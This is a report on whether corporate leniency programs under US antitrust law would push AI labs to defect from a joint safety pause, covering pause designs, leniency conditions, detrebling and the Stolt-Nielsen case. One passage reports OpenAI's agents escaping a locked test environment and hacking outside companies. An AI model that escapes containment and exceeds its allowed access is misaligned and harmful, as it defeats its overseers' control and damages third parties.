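# Corporate leniency programs and the incentive for a pausing AI lab to defect

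## Joint AI pauses, cartel law and the argument that leniency undermines them

A corporate leniency program lets the first cartel member that confesses and helps prove the case against the others escape prosecution or a fine. Competition authorities in the United States, the European Union and many other jurisdictions run such programs. They are meant to make cartels hard to sustain, since each member knows that any other could report the group and escape the penalties the rest would face.

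A joint pause is an agreement among competing AI developers to stop or slow specified development or releases for safety reasons. Its purpose is very different from that of price fixing, but it is still a promise among rivals to hold products back from the market, and competition law treats such promises with great suspicion. If a joint pause counts as a cartel, leniency may be available to any lab that joins one, which would give each lab a reason to confess first.

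### Designs for a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett developed the idea in "Coordinated pausing" (2023), a proposal for developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, summarizes their scheme in five steps. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. Other developers are notified and do the same with their similar models. Developers then analyze the capability and put safety precautions in place. They resume work only once the models reach defined safety thresholds.

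This is narrower than what most people mean by a "pause". A failed test triggers it, and it covers the failing model and others like it. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, by contrast, called on all labs to pause training runs for six months. It drew tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

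Alaga and Schuett described several versions of the scheme, which differ in who promises what to whom. Under voluntary pausing, labs promise nothing, and a lab whose model fails an evaluation decides for itself whether to stop, with public pressure as the only outside pressure to do so. Under a formal pausing agreement, the labs negotiate a contract with one another that commits them to commission a third party to run the evaluations, notify the other signatories of any failure, and halt certain research and development until the thresholds are met.

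In the version with a common auditor, rival labs have no contract with each other. Each lab signs separately with the same outside auditor, who tests all the frontier models it develops. Each promises to pause when its own model fails or when the auditor reports that another lab's has. One lab's failed test therefore stops another lab's work even if the labs never meet. Alaga and Schuett also considered a version in which a law or regulation requires the pause, so the labs don't need to agree on anything.

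In its Charter, as Felstead quoted it in 2025, OpenAI had already promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting the other project would presumably require that project's consent. The Charter left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", which could turn a unilateral policy into a deal between competitors.

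### The public statements of June to September 2026

The idea came under active discussion on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the essay "When AI Builds Itself". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote it (Quartz, 2026). The essay discusses recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems can design and build their own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up.

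Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic favored a pause only if several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to stop on the same terms and could verify that the others had stopped. Clark and Favaro saw little use in pausing alone, which "would change who the front-runner is" without creating any wider deliberation. They added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Felstead accepts that these are all sensible design choices, but points out that to an antitrust lawyer they read like the terms of a detailed agreement among direct competitors.

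On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. OpenAI paused its model training unilaterally. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the pause, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

A week later, on July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included senior executives. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI (thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask the labs to agree on anything among themselves. Press coverage often described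 the statement as a call for a slowdown, though its request was more modest. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

By early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as quoted in Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published by Anthropic's chief executive on September 12, proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do immediately and on its own. Frontier companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Governments would seek coordination with authoritarian states. Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean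 halting training, but a binding agreement to slow down is still a joint pause in the sense used here. He conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all replied in agreement on September 12. Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*, included Hassabis's post in a New York Times story dated September 12, and an Associated Press report, carried by Fortune as *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), puts all three replies on the same day as the essay. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, named only Altman and Musk in a headline that afternoon, and so did The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* the following morning,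 most likely because Hassabis posted later than the other two.

Public agreement among four rivals that progress should slow falls well short of a pact about what to stop and when. Paying subscribers nonetheless sued the companies within the week, alleging that the exchange was itself an unlawful agreement. Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a statute that would include speed limits. Such a statute is closer to the legally required version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme than to a contract among labs.

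### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main American statute against cartels. Its first section, titled *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty* in the U.S. Code, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation requires an agreement, so a lab that decides on its own to stop work does not violate section 1, even if its rivals happen to stop as well.

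Courts judge agreements between competitors by one of two main standards. For most agreements they apply the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A smaller group is per se illegal, meaning that courts condemn the agreement without examining its reasons or effects. Price-fixing is the standard example. Agreements to restrict output are also per se illegal, and Felstead defines these broadly to include limits on a product's development or availability as well as its production.

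The boundaries of the per se category are not firm. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about the broadcasting of college football, the Supreme Court wrote that horizontal price-fixing and output limitation are ordinarily illegal per se because they are so likely to be anticompetitive. It declined to apply that rule to the NCAA because a sports league cannot exist unless competitors agree on some things. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they have little experience with, and they have little experience with AI safety pauses.

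A pause that escaped the per se rule could still be unlawful, because courts applying the rule of reason weigh benefits to competition, and safety is a different kind of benefit. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defense as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead reads that decision as a warning to labs but allows that a court might look more favorably on a monitored pause aimed at catastrophic risks that fall mostly on outsiders.

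Felstead applies the two standards to the designs above and arrives at a rough ordering of legal risk, which no court has tested. Voluntary pausing raises little concern because it involves no agreement. A formal pausing agreement carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation. The common auditor falls in between. With independent, non-discretionary tests, the labs could argue for the rule of reason, but the cross-commitments still work much like an output restraint. A pause that the law requires is not a violation.

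Section 1 supports both criminal prosecutions and civil suits, and enforcers largely choose which to bring. Only the Department of Justice can prosecute, through its Antitrust Division ("the Division"), and in practice it reserves criminal charges for per se illegal agreements. Its manual describes the key element of a criminal case as an agreement to fix prices, rig bids or allocate markets. The manual also treats the agreement itself as the offense, so prosecutors don't need to prove any further act. If a joint pause is a crime, the labs therefore commit it when they agree to pause, even if none of them ever stops a training run.

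Many more parties can bring civil cases. The Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring them, state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents, and private plaintiffs can sue for damages, which courts triple.

A convicted corporation faces a fine of up to $100 million, though a general federal sentencing provision allows up to twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is higher. A convicted individual faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. A lab with a multi-billion-dollar valuation could probably absorb a $100 million fine, but the people who negotiated the pause could not pass a prison term on to the company.

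### The American leniency program

Leniency is a promise not to prosecute or fine a cartel member, or to reduce its fine, if it confesses and cooperates. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division first offered it in 1978. According to *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Antitrust Division's Leniency Program* (Hammond and Barnett, 2008), the Division substantially revised the program with a Corporate Leniency Policy in 1993 and added a policy for individuals a year later. After 1993, according to JD Supra, companies that found a cartel in their own ranks rushed to be the first to report it. By the early 2020s fewer were coming forward, and on April 4, 2022 the Division revised the policy to try to revive the program. PYMNTS reported that Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Division, spoke of "the costs of losing the race for leniency." The revised policy covers criminal violations of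 the Sherman Act and provides that an applicant who meets its conditions will not face criminal charges (Department of Justice, 2022). That promise would therefore do little for a lab whose pause could lead only to a civil suit.

### Resuming and reporting

A lab can defect from a joint pause by resuming the paused work, openly or in secret, or by confessing the agreement to a competition authority in return for leniency.

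Breaking the pause and reporting it to the Antitrust Division are separate acts, and a lab can do either alone. A lab might restart training on a cluster its rivals do not know about and avoid the Division, since a confession would invite questions about everything it had been doing. Another lab might report the agreement but continue to pause on its own, which section 1 of the Sherman Act does not prohibit. Such a lab could sincerely believe in the pause, with lawyers who have concluded that the agreement is a crime and want protection for the company, and safety researchers who still want to go slowly.

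A lab in a joint pause may be tempted to resume development or to report the pause to the authorities. Resuming would let it gain ground on rivals that have stopped, and this incentive would exist even without antitrust law. Axios and many others have described it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. The incentive to report comes from antitrust law itself, which exposes the participants to penalties but exempts the first to confess.

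The remedies differ as well. Verification can deter a lab from resuming training, because a secret run is much harder to hide when outside evaluators sit inside each lab. The evaluators cannot stop a general counsel from contacting the Division, and their presence may make that contact more productive, since a record good enough to reassure rivals would also be good evidence for a prosecutor. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection) also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

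### The argument in five premises

The case that leniency makes a joint pause unstable concerns reporting. It has five premises:

1. The pause is a crime that leniency covers.
2. A lab that reports the pause would qualify for leniency.
3. Immunity is worth more to that lab than the pause.
4. Each lab expects its rivals to reason in the same way.
5. Labs with those expectations race to report, so the pause collapses, or they foresee the race and never agree to pause.

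The first two premises are legal claims, and either can fail without the other. Pausing voluntarily or to comply with a statute is not a crime, so the argument fails for those designs. A formal agreement might well be a crime, but the authority could still refuse leniency to a lab that reported it, for instance because the labs had announced their pause to the press and the authority had little left to learn.

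The value of immunity depends partly on what the other labs do, which links the third premise to the fourth. If no rival will ever report and no prosecutor takes an interest, immunity protects a lab from nothing, and a lab that values the pause at all should keep it. Once a lab believes that a rival is about to confess, it can no longer keep the pause, and must either report first to get immunity or face charges. A lab that would have preferred to keep the pause may then report it only because it fears being charged.

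## What the first company to confess must do and what it receives

To receive leniency, a company must confess fully and, usually, cooperate for years. In return, it avoids criminal charges, and if it also helps the cartel's victims with their lawsuits, it owes them far less than its fellow conspirators do. The Justice Department sets out these terms in *Criminal Enforcement*, a chapter of the Justice Manual, its handbook for federal prosecutors. The department's Antitrust Division supplements the manual with answers to frequently asked questions and model letters for applicants.

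These terms may change. The April 2022 revision was the first substantive one since 1993, according to Vaala, Seebald and Wesley (2022), in *DOJ Antitrust Division’s Updates to Long-Standing Leniency Program Trigger Concern*. Wilts (2025), in *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program*, quoted Omeed Assefi, who then ran the Division's criminal enforcement, as expecting "material changes" before he left. Nine months later, a former Division official writing in King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division’s New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) still treated the existing FAQs as current policy. A new version would not affect a company that already had a marker, because the Division reviews each application under the policy in force when the applicant received its marker, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Leniency Policy* (2025).

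### From marker to final letter

An application normally begins when a company's lawyer contacts the Division and asks for a marker, which holds the company's place at the front of the line while it gathers evidence. The lawyer must report some sign that the client committed a criminal antitrust violation and describe the conduct in general terms. The lawyer must also name the client and identify the industry, product or service precisely enough for the Division to check whether leniency is still available. While one applicant holds a marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy.

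The Division deliberately keeps this threshold low. *A Matter of Trust*, a speech Powers gave in early 2020 as a senior Division official, urged companies to come in "at the first hint of cartel activity". Evidence of contacts with competitors can be enough, even if the client isn't ready to admit a crime and the lawyer can't yet tell whether the contacts led to an agreement, whether the agreement is per se illegal or whether it affected the American market. If the company then finds that it committed no crime, it can withdraw the marker or let it expire. A lab whose lawyers were unsure whether a joint pause was legal could therefore take a marker first and work out the answer afterwards.

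Next the company has to "perfect" the marker by giving the Division enough information to justify a conditional leniency letter. Its lawyers interview employees, collect documents from every country where the company keeps them, and make proffers, which are summaries of what the witnesses and documents would show. This takes longer than it used to because, as Powers explained, proffers and a few damning documents no longer satisfy the Division, whose staff almost always want to interview several witnesses themselves.

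The conditional letter is the first grant of leniency. Leniency remains conditional while the company supplies evidence of the conspiracy and shows that it meets the policy's conditions. The Division expects active help until the last prosecution ends, and may ask employees to assist with covert investigation of the other members. If one employee refuses to cooperate, the Division can still issue the letter but exclude that person. *In Recent Comments DOJ Antitrust Division Signals No Special Treatment* (Hockeimer, Broz and colleagues, 2025) reported that Assefi had signaled a change requiring applicants to provide grand jury and trial testimony.

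The Division normally issues the final letter only after it has finished the investigation and any resulting prosecutions. Until then, it can still withdraw the promise it made in exchange for the company's confession to a crime.

### The conditions for Type A and Type B leniency

Type A leniency is for a company that reports before the Division has begun an investigation or heard about the conspiracy from any other source. Type B leniency is for a company that does not qualify for Type A but reports while the Division still lacks the evidence to convict it. Under either type, the company must meet these conditions:

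- It reports the illegal activity promptly after discovering it.
- It reports its own part candidly and completely. The confession has to come from the company itself, and separate confessions by individual executives are not enough.
- It gives timely, truthful and complete cooperation for as long as the investigation lasts.
- It uses its best efforts to compensate the injured parties, repair the harm and improve its compliance program.
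- It did not coerce anyone into joining the conspiracy and clearly was not its leader or originator.

The two types differ as follows.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| What the Division may already know | Nothing from any other source; no investigation under way | Anything short of evidence likely to convict the applicant |
| Cooperation | Must be complete and continuing | Must also advance the investigation |
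| Place in line | No earlier source of information | First to qualify for leniency |
| Fairness to others | No separate test | The Division must find that leniency would not be unfair |
| Current directors, officers and employees | The Division will not charge those who cooperate | The Division decides whether to protect them |

Type B leaves much more to the prosecutors. They alone decide whether their evidence would probably sustain a conviction, and an applicant can't know in advance how much evidence they have. They also judge whether leniency would be fair, based on the nature of the offense, the applicant's role and criminal history, and how late it came forward. Under the Justice Department's 1993 *Corporate Leniency Policy*, now archived, the fairness test became harder to meet as the Division got closer to a winnable case. Late applicants should probably expect the same under the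 current rules.

The current policy is harder on ringleaders than the 1993 policy was. The 1993 policy excluded a company that had clearly led a cartel from what is now Type A, but the company could still apply under the alternative rules that became Type B, whether or not an investigation had begun. Under those rules, having led the cartel was only one consideration in the fairness test. It now disqualifies a company under both types, which could matter to whichever lab first proposed a pause.

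The Antitrust Division added the duty to report promptly in 2022. Before that, a company that discovered it was part of a cartel had to take "prompt and effective action" to end its part, but it could then keep quiet and wait to confess until an investigation began. In *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy*, the Justice Department press release announcing the revision, Jonathan Kanter warned boards and executives against "sitting on their hands" after detecting an antitrust crime. The manual's list of conditions no longer mentions ending the conduct, although a company that kept conspiring could not credibly claim to be repairing the harm.

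The clock starts at discovery, which the Division defined in a 1998 policy statement as the earliest date on which either the board or the company's lawyers, inside or outside, learned of the conduct. *United States of America v. Stolt-Nielsen S.A., et al* (Kauffman, 2007), a federal court decision on the revocation of leniency, used that definition. The definition suits a price-fixing scheme that sales managers hide from headquarters, but in a joint pause the lawyers would presumably know about the agreement before anyone signed it.

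Under the manual, a company that reports itself but fails one of the leniency policy's conditions cannot get a declination, a decision by prosecutors to drop the matter without charges. The policy is the Division's only program for voluntary disclosure.

### One recipient per conspiracy

Under the FAQs, as King & Spalding quotes them, "only one organization or individual can receive leniency per conspiracy", so a company can lose it to a rival or to one of its own employees. Powers said that in a number of investigations a company had missed leniency by days or even hours, and that the Division had then prosecuted top executives of such companies.

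The packaged seafood investigation illustrates the penalties a company can face when another confesses first. StarKist pleaded guilty and paid a $100 million fine, the maximum under the Sherman Act itself. Bumble Bee Foods pleaded guilty and paid $25 million, which the court kept low because the company could not afford more. Prosecutors charged four executives of the two companies. Three pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted the fourth, Bumble Bee's former chief executive. If either company had obtained leniency, it would have paid no criminal fine and none of its employees would have faced prosecution.

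The Division can still recommend a lower fine for a company that was not the first to confess, if it pleads guilty and cooperates. The reduction is larger for earlier and more useful help. A company with an effective compliance program may also ask for a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company meets certain terms. Defense lawyers had suggested to the Division that this option might tempt companies to delay reporting. Powers replied that prompt self-reporting is one of the factors prosecutors consider before offering such an agreement, and that requests for markers had held steady since the option appeared. A deferred prosecution agreement also gives employees no immunity and the company no relief from triple damages.

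### Triple damages and the leniency recipient

A cartel member can owe civil damages as well as criminal fines. Courts triple the damages that customers win and hold the members jointly and severally liable, so customers can collect the entire judgment from any one member, however small its share of the sales. If leniency covered only criminal charges, confessing might expose a company to customer claims large enough to bankrupt it.

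Congress limited the civil damages a leniency recipient can owe in the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act of 2004 (ACPERA). The law was originally temporary and lapsed in June 2020, but Congress revived it and made it permanent that October. Under the current version, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, a leniency recipient that cooperates with the plaintiffs owes them no more than their actual damages on its own sales of the affected goods or services. Any money the plaintiffs recover from its cooperating executives counts toward the same limit. The limit applies to suits under the Sherman Act and similar state laws. Lawyers call this detrebling, although the relief from joint liability can be worth more than the relief from triple damages.

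Suppose four companies with equal sales run a cartel that costs customers $1 billion. The customers sue and win, and the court triples the damages to $3 billion. Without leniency, each company could owe the full $3 billion. If one of them has leniency and cooperates, it owes at most $250 million, the actual damages on its quarter of the sales.

ACPERA does not reduce the joint liability of B, C and D, according to the U.S. Code, and it does not specify how a court should credit A's payment. In ordinary antitrust cases, courts triple the damages and then subtract what other defendants have paid in settlements. Under that approach, B, C and D would jointly owe $2.75 billion.

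| | No company has leniency | A has leniency and cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| The most A could owe | $3 billion | $250 million |
| The most B, C or D could owe | $3 billion | $2.75 billion, once A has paid |
| A's payment if the others split the rest evenly | $750 million | $250 million |
| Payment by each of B, C and D on an even split | $750 million | About $917 million |

The customers still receive $3 billion in total. A pays $500 million less than it would under an even split, and its three rivals pay that amount instead. If a court subtracted A's share of the harm before tripling, the rivals would jointly owe $2.25 billion, but the statute gives little support for that method.

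Settlements can make the outcome even more uneven. Each one reduces what the remaining defendants owe by only the amount paid, even if the settling company was responsible for much more of the harm. If B settles early for $400 million and C for $600 million, D goes to trial facing $1.75 billion, seven times the actual damages on its own sales. D cannot make B or C contribute more, because the Supreme Court held in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981) that antitrust defendants have no right to contribution from one another. Companies that miss out on leniency therefore have reason to settle quickly.

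These figures assume that the customers can prove a loss and tie it to sales. It is unclear how a court would apply the formula to a joint pause, since the affected product might be a model that no lab ever sold.

A's $250 million limit also depends on the judge in the civil case finding that A gave the plaintiffs "satisfactory cooperation". At a minimum, A has to tell them everything it knows that might be relevant and hand over all potentially relevant documents, wherever they are. It must also use its best efforts to get the employees covered by its leniency letter to sit for interviews and testify. The judge considers how promptly A did these things. If the Division has obtained a court order holding up the civil case to protect its prosecution, A must provide the delayed material without unreasonable delay once the order ends.

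Courts have not precisely defined satisfactory cooperation, according to Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). A leniency recipient may therefore have to give the plaintiffs all of its evidence before it knows whether the judge will limit its liability. If the judge refuses, it faces triple damages and joint liability, and the plaintiffs already have its confession.

### What a recipient still faces

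A company that receives leniency must use its best efforts to make restitution rather than keep what it gained from the cartel. The American Antitrust Institute (2021) points out in a commentary that ACPERA fits with this duty because it preserves liability for actual damages. A payment to plaintiffs under ACPERA would presumably count toward restitution, so the company would not have to pay for the same loss twice. It still owes successful plaintiffs their legal costs and reasonable attorney's fees.

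The limit on damages does not apply to some plaintiffs. ACPERA's definition of a claimant leaves out a state or local government that sues over its own losses, so a state agency that bought from the cartel could still seek triple damages from the leniency recipient. The limit appears to cover suits that a state brings on behalf of its residents. Another section of the U.S. Code entitles the federal government to triple damages when a cartel injures it as a buyer, but Powers said the Division would give leniency recipients the benefit of detrebling in any such claim it brought.

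The promise not to prosecute is also narrow, covering only the antitrust conspiracy that the company reported. If employees also committed fraud or destroyed evidence, the leniency policy gives the company no assurance about those crimes. The company would have to apply separately for a second cartel. The promise does not bind state enforcers or the Federal Trade Commission.

Foreign authorities decide for themselves whom to charge or fine, so a company that operates in several jurisdictions may need to apply for leniency in each. Powers acknowledged that defense lawyers cite the expense of reporting and cooperating in many places at once as a reason not to seek leniency at all. This expense could be significant for AI developers, which sell the same models almost everywhere.

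Confessing also alerts customers who may not have known they had a claim, and the company's later cooperation gives them the evidence to prove it. King & Spalding accepts that civil liability may make leniency too costly for some companies, though the main point of its article is that delay has become riskier. A company that doubts anyone else will report has to weigh the large, nearly certain cost of confessing against a much larger cost that it may never face if it stays silent.

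### Revocation and the Stolt-Nielsen case

The Division can revoke a conditional letter if it concludes that the company did not meet the conditions or has stopped cooperating. According to Powers, it had done so only once as of early 2020, with Stolt-Nielsen, a shipping firm whose tankers carry chemicals and other bulk liquids.

Starting in 1998, Stolt-Nielsen divided up customers with two competitors, Odfjell and Jo Tankers. Early in 2002 its general counsel, Paul O'Brien, found a memo weighing the merits of "continued coop" with Odfjell. He warned Samuel Cooperman, the chairman of the tanker business, and resigned soon afterwards. The company rewrote its antitrust policy, held compulsory training worldwide and sent the new rules to its competitors, but it did not contact the Antitrust Division. O'Brien sued, and the Wall Street Journal reported his allegations on November 22, 2002.

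Stolt-Nielsen's outside lawyer then called the Division and learned that the article had already prompted an investigation but no company had yet secured immunity. The Division gave Stolt-Nielsen a marker on December 17 and a conditional leniency agreement on January 15, 2003. Richard Wingfield, the manager who had been running the customer allocation scheme, found a combined list of the customers the companies had allotted to one another. With this and other evidence, the Division obtained guilty pleas from Odfjell and Jo Tankers, fines totaling $62 million, and prison terms of three or four months for three of their executives. Before Stolt-Nielsen came forward, the Division did not have enough evidence to convict any company in the industry.

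The Division suspended the agreement less than three months after signing it. Stolt-Nielsen had represented that it took prompt and effective action to end its part in the conspiracy after discovering it, but the Division now believed that Wingfield had kept colluding until late 2002. Prosecutors charged him in June 2003 and revoked the company's leniency in March 2004. Under the agreement, they could now use everything Stolt-Nielsen and its employees had handed over as evidence against the company.

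Stolt-Nielsen asked a federal court to forbid an indictment and won in January 2005. The court of appeals reversed. Ambro (2006), in *Stolt-Nielsen, S.A. v. United States of America*, held that judges can enforce an immunity agreement but, outside a few special situations, only after prosecutors have brought charges. On this view the agreement protects a company from conviction but not from indictment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (*High Court Will Not Review Federal Court’s Authority to Block Antitrust Indictment*, 2006). An indictment alone could do great damage to a company whose business depends on investors and government customers, so a defense available only after indictment protects such a company much less than the word "immunity" implies.

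A grand jury indicted Stolt-Nielsen, Cooperman and Wingfield in September 2006. Judge Bruce Kauffman dismissed the indictment the following year after a hearing. He required the Division to prove a material breach, and he resolved ambiguities in the agreement against the Division because it had written the agreement. He read "prompt and effective action" to mean a diligent effort to stop, which did not require every improper contact to end at once. He found no credible evidence that Stolt-Nielsen had taken part in the conspiracy after March 2002. He concluded that the companies had competed fiercely for the three contracts that the Division presented as proof of continued collusion.

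Much of the evidence against Stolt-Nielsen came from the competitors it had reported. When the Division suspended the agreement, it had interviewed only one person from the rival companies, a Jo Tankers employee who received immunity for his testimony. The other witnesses from Odfjell and Jo Tankers also testified under cooperation deals. Kauffman observed that they had a strong motive to retaliate against Stolt-Nielsen for implicating them. Any company that reports its partners takes this risk, because the partners' best remaining option is often to cooperate too, and they can offer prosecutors a reason to doubt the first confession.

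The Justice Department announced on December 21, 2007 that it would not appeal, according to May (2007). Stolt-Nielsen kept its immunity, but it had spent more than four and a half years unsure whether it would.

Stolt-Nielsen might not qualify for leniency under the current policy. Judge Kauffman's ruling depended on how quickly the company had tried to stop conspiring, but the Antitrust Division now requires applicants to report promptly. The company's general counsel had known about the memo for most of a year before anyone called the Division.

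## Whether a safety pause would qualify for US leniency

Stolt-Nielsen had confessed to customer allocation, a standard antitrust crime, and the dispute was over how soon it had stopped. For a lab that reported a joint pause, the first question would be whether the pause was a crime at all, because the Division grants leniency only for a "criminal conspiracy". In the manual, the Justice Department ties that phrase to section 1 of the Sherman Act and to section 3(a), which applies the same ban in the District of Columbia and the US territories. The answer, and whether the lab would meet the other conditions, depends partly on the labs' own choices, such as whether to announce the pause.

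### The limit to criminal conspiracies

On its face, the Sherman Act makes every breach of section 1 a felony, and the Division chooses which to prosecute as crimes and which to treat as civil violations. The manual's leniency rules do not list the kinds of conspiracy they cover, but the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy*, the web page through which companies apply, describes the corporate policy as "specifically tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging, and market allocation crimes".

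A joint pause does not fix prices or rig bids. It might divide a market if the labs agreed on who could work on which capabilities, but a simple promise to stop training would not. Still, the Division seems unlikely to turn a lab away on that ground. The page uses the phrase to explain why antitrust leniency differs from the department's other self-disclosure policies. The same office also decides both whom to charge and who gets leniency, so prosecutors who believed a pause was a crime would have little reason to refuse a witness to it.

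If prosecutors refused leniency because they saw no crime, the lab would not need to fear charges from them, at least for a while. But the general limitation period for federal crimes is five years, and for a conspiracy it normally starts only when the agreement ends, so a later administration could still prosecute a pause that an earlier one had tolerated.

### The case for treating a pause as a per se offense

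Felstead's argument for per se condemnation is that a joint pause restricts output. Restricting output can do the same harm as price-fixing, since buyers who compete for a smaller supply pay more. With AI models, the harm would more likely be to quality, because subscribers would keep paying for a model that improved more slowly.

*NCAA v. Board of Regents* helps the labs less than it first appears to. The NCAA's television plan capped the number of football games that colleges could broadcast. The Supreme Court did not apply the per se rule to the plan, but still struck it down under the rule of reason. The Court did not need a detailed study of the market because the plan limited output on its face. AI labs also have a weaker claim to the rule of reason than the colleges did, because each lab can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent.

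In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure, an argument much closer to the labs'. Their code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The Court did not deny that bad engineering can kill people, but it refused to consider the argument because the rule of reason does not allow a defense that competition itself is unreasonable. It added that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. A lab would be making the same argument if it defended a pause by saying that racing forces everyone to cut corners on safety.

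Both cases were civil, however. Two universities sued the NCAA, and the Justice Department sued the engineers for an order against their ban. The engineers had published an express restraint on competition among rivals and defended it on safety grounds, but prosecutors indicted nobody. Of the well-known precedents, the engineers' case is probably the closest to an openly declared safety pause, and it ended in the kind of proceeding where leniency doesn't help.

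### The case for the rule of reason

The labs' better argument is that a pause can work as a safety standard. In the engineers' case, the Court accepted that some professional rules regulate and promote competition, and that courts should judge them under the rule of reason. An agreement to hold back any model that fails a defined test of dangerous capabilities resembles such a rule. Customers would know that the models on sale had passed, and the labs would still compete on everything else. A flat six-month halt to all large training runs is much harder to describe this way, because no lab could end its own halt by making a safer model.

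Practicing lawyers disagree about how much safety cooperation current law allows. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that labs can do more collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) offered its contributors two answers to the question, one of which was that existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation. Someone who holds that view can still think a broad halt is illegal, because it would not be narrowly tailored.

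Prosecutors also have reasons for caution. The Division had challenged agreements between employers not to recruit one another's workers only in civil suits before it began to charge them as crimes. In 2022 a jury acquitted the dialysis company DaVita and its former chief executive in one of the first such trials. The judge had told jurors that the government must prove a purpose of allocating the market. Labs that had paused for safety would ask for a similar instruction, but they might not get it. The Supreme Court has held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires intent, but lower courts have generally found an intent to enter the agreement sufficient when the agreement is illegal per se, and on that view a good motive is no defense.

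Felstead reported in June 2026 that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had opened a joint public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration among competitors, and that several submissions sought protection for AI safety work. The department's Antitrust Division would find it awkward to prosecute labs for conduct on which it had just invited comments.

Officials have nonetheless shown little sympathy for the labs. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation. He was giving a personal opinion, and the FTC cannot bring criminal charges. But his suspicion, that safety is a cover for shutting out smaller rivals, is the one most likely to turn a civil matter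 into a criminal one. A Law360 headline put the same idea more bluntly: *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

There is a serious risk that a civil court would hold a formal agreement to halt training per se illegal. A criminal indictment looks unlikely if the labs announced the pause, tied it to tests and were clearly sincere about it. An indictment becomes much more likely if the labs hid the agreement or discussed profit margins more than safety in their messages.

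### When enforcers only sue

Leniency protects a company from criminal charges, and a purely civil case has none. The Division could sue for an injunction, as it did against the engineers, and a lab that had confessed would be a defendant like the others.

A lab might still want leniency because it limits private damages to single damages instead of triple. This limit, called detrebling, is available only to a company that has a leniency agreement with the Division, and the Division makes such agreements only for crimes. A lab facing only a customer suit would therefore have to persuade federal prosecutors that it had committed a felony. Its lawyers would probably advise it to defend the suit instead.

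### Buist v. Anthropic

The first lawsuit over an alleged joint pause is a civil case of this kind. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on September 18, 2026, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint has a single count, under section 1, and that the plaintiffs seek triple damages and an injunction on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers.

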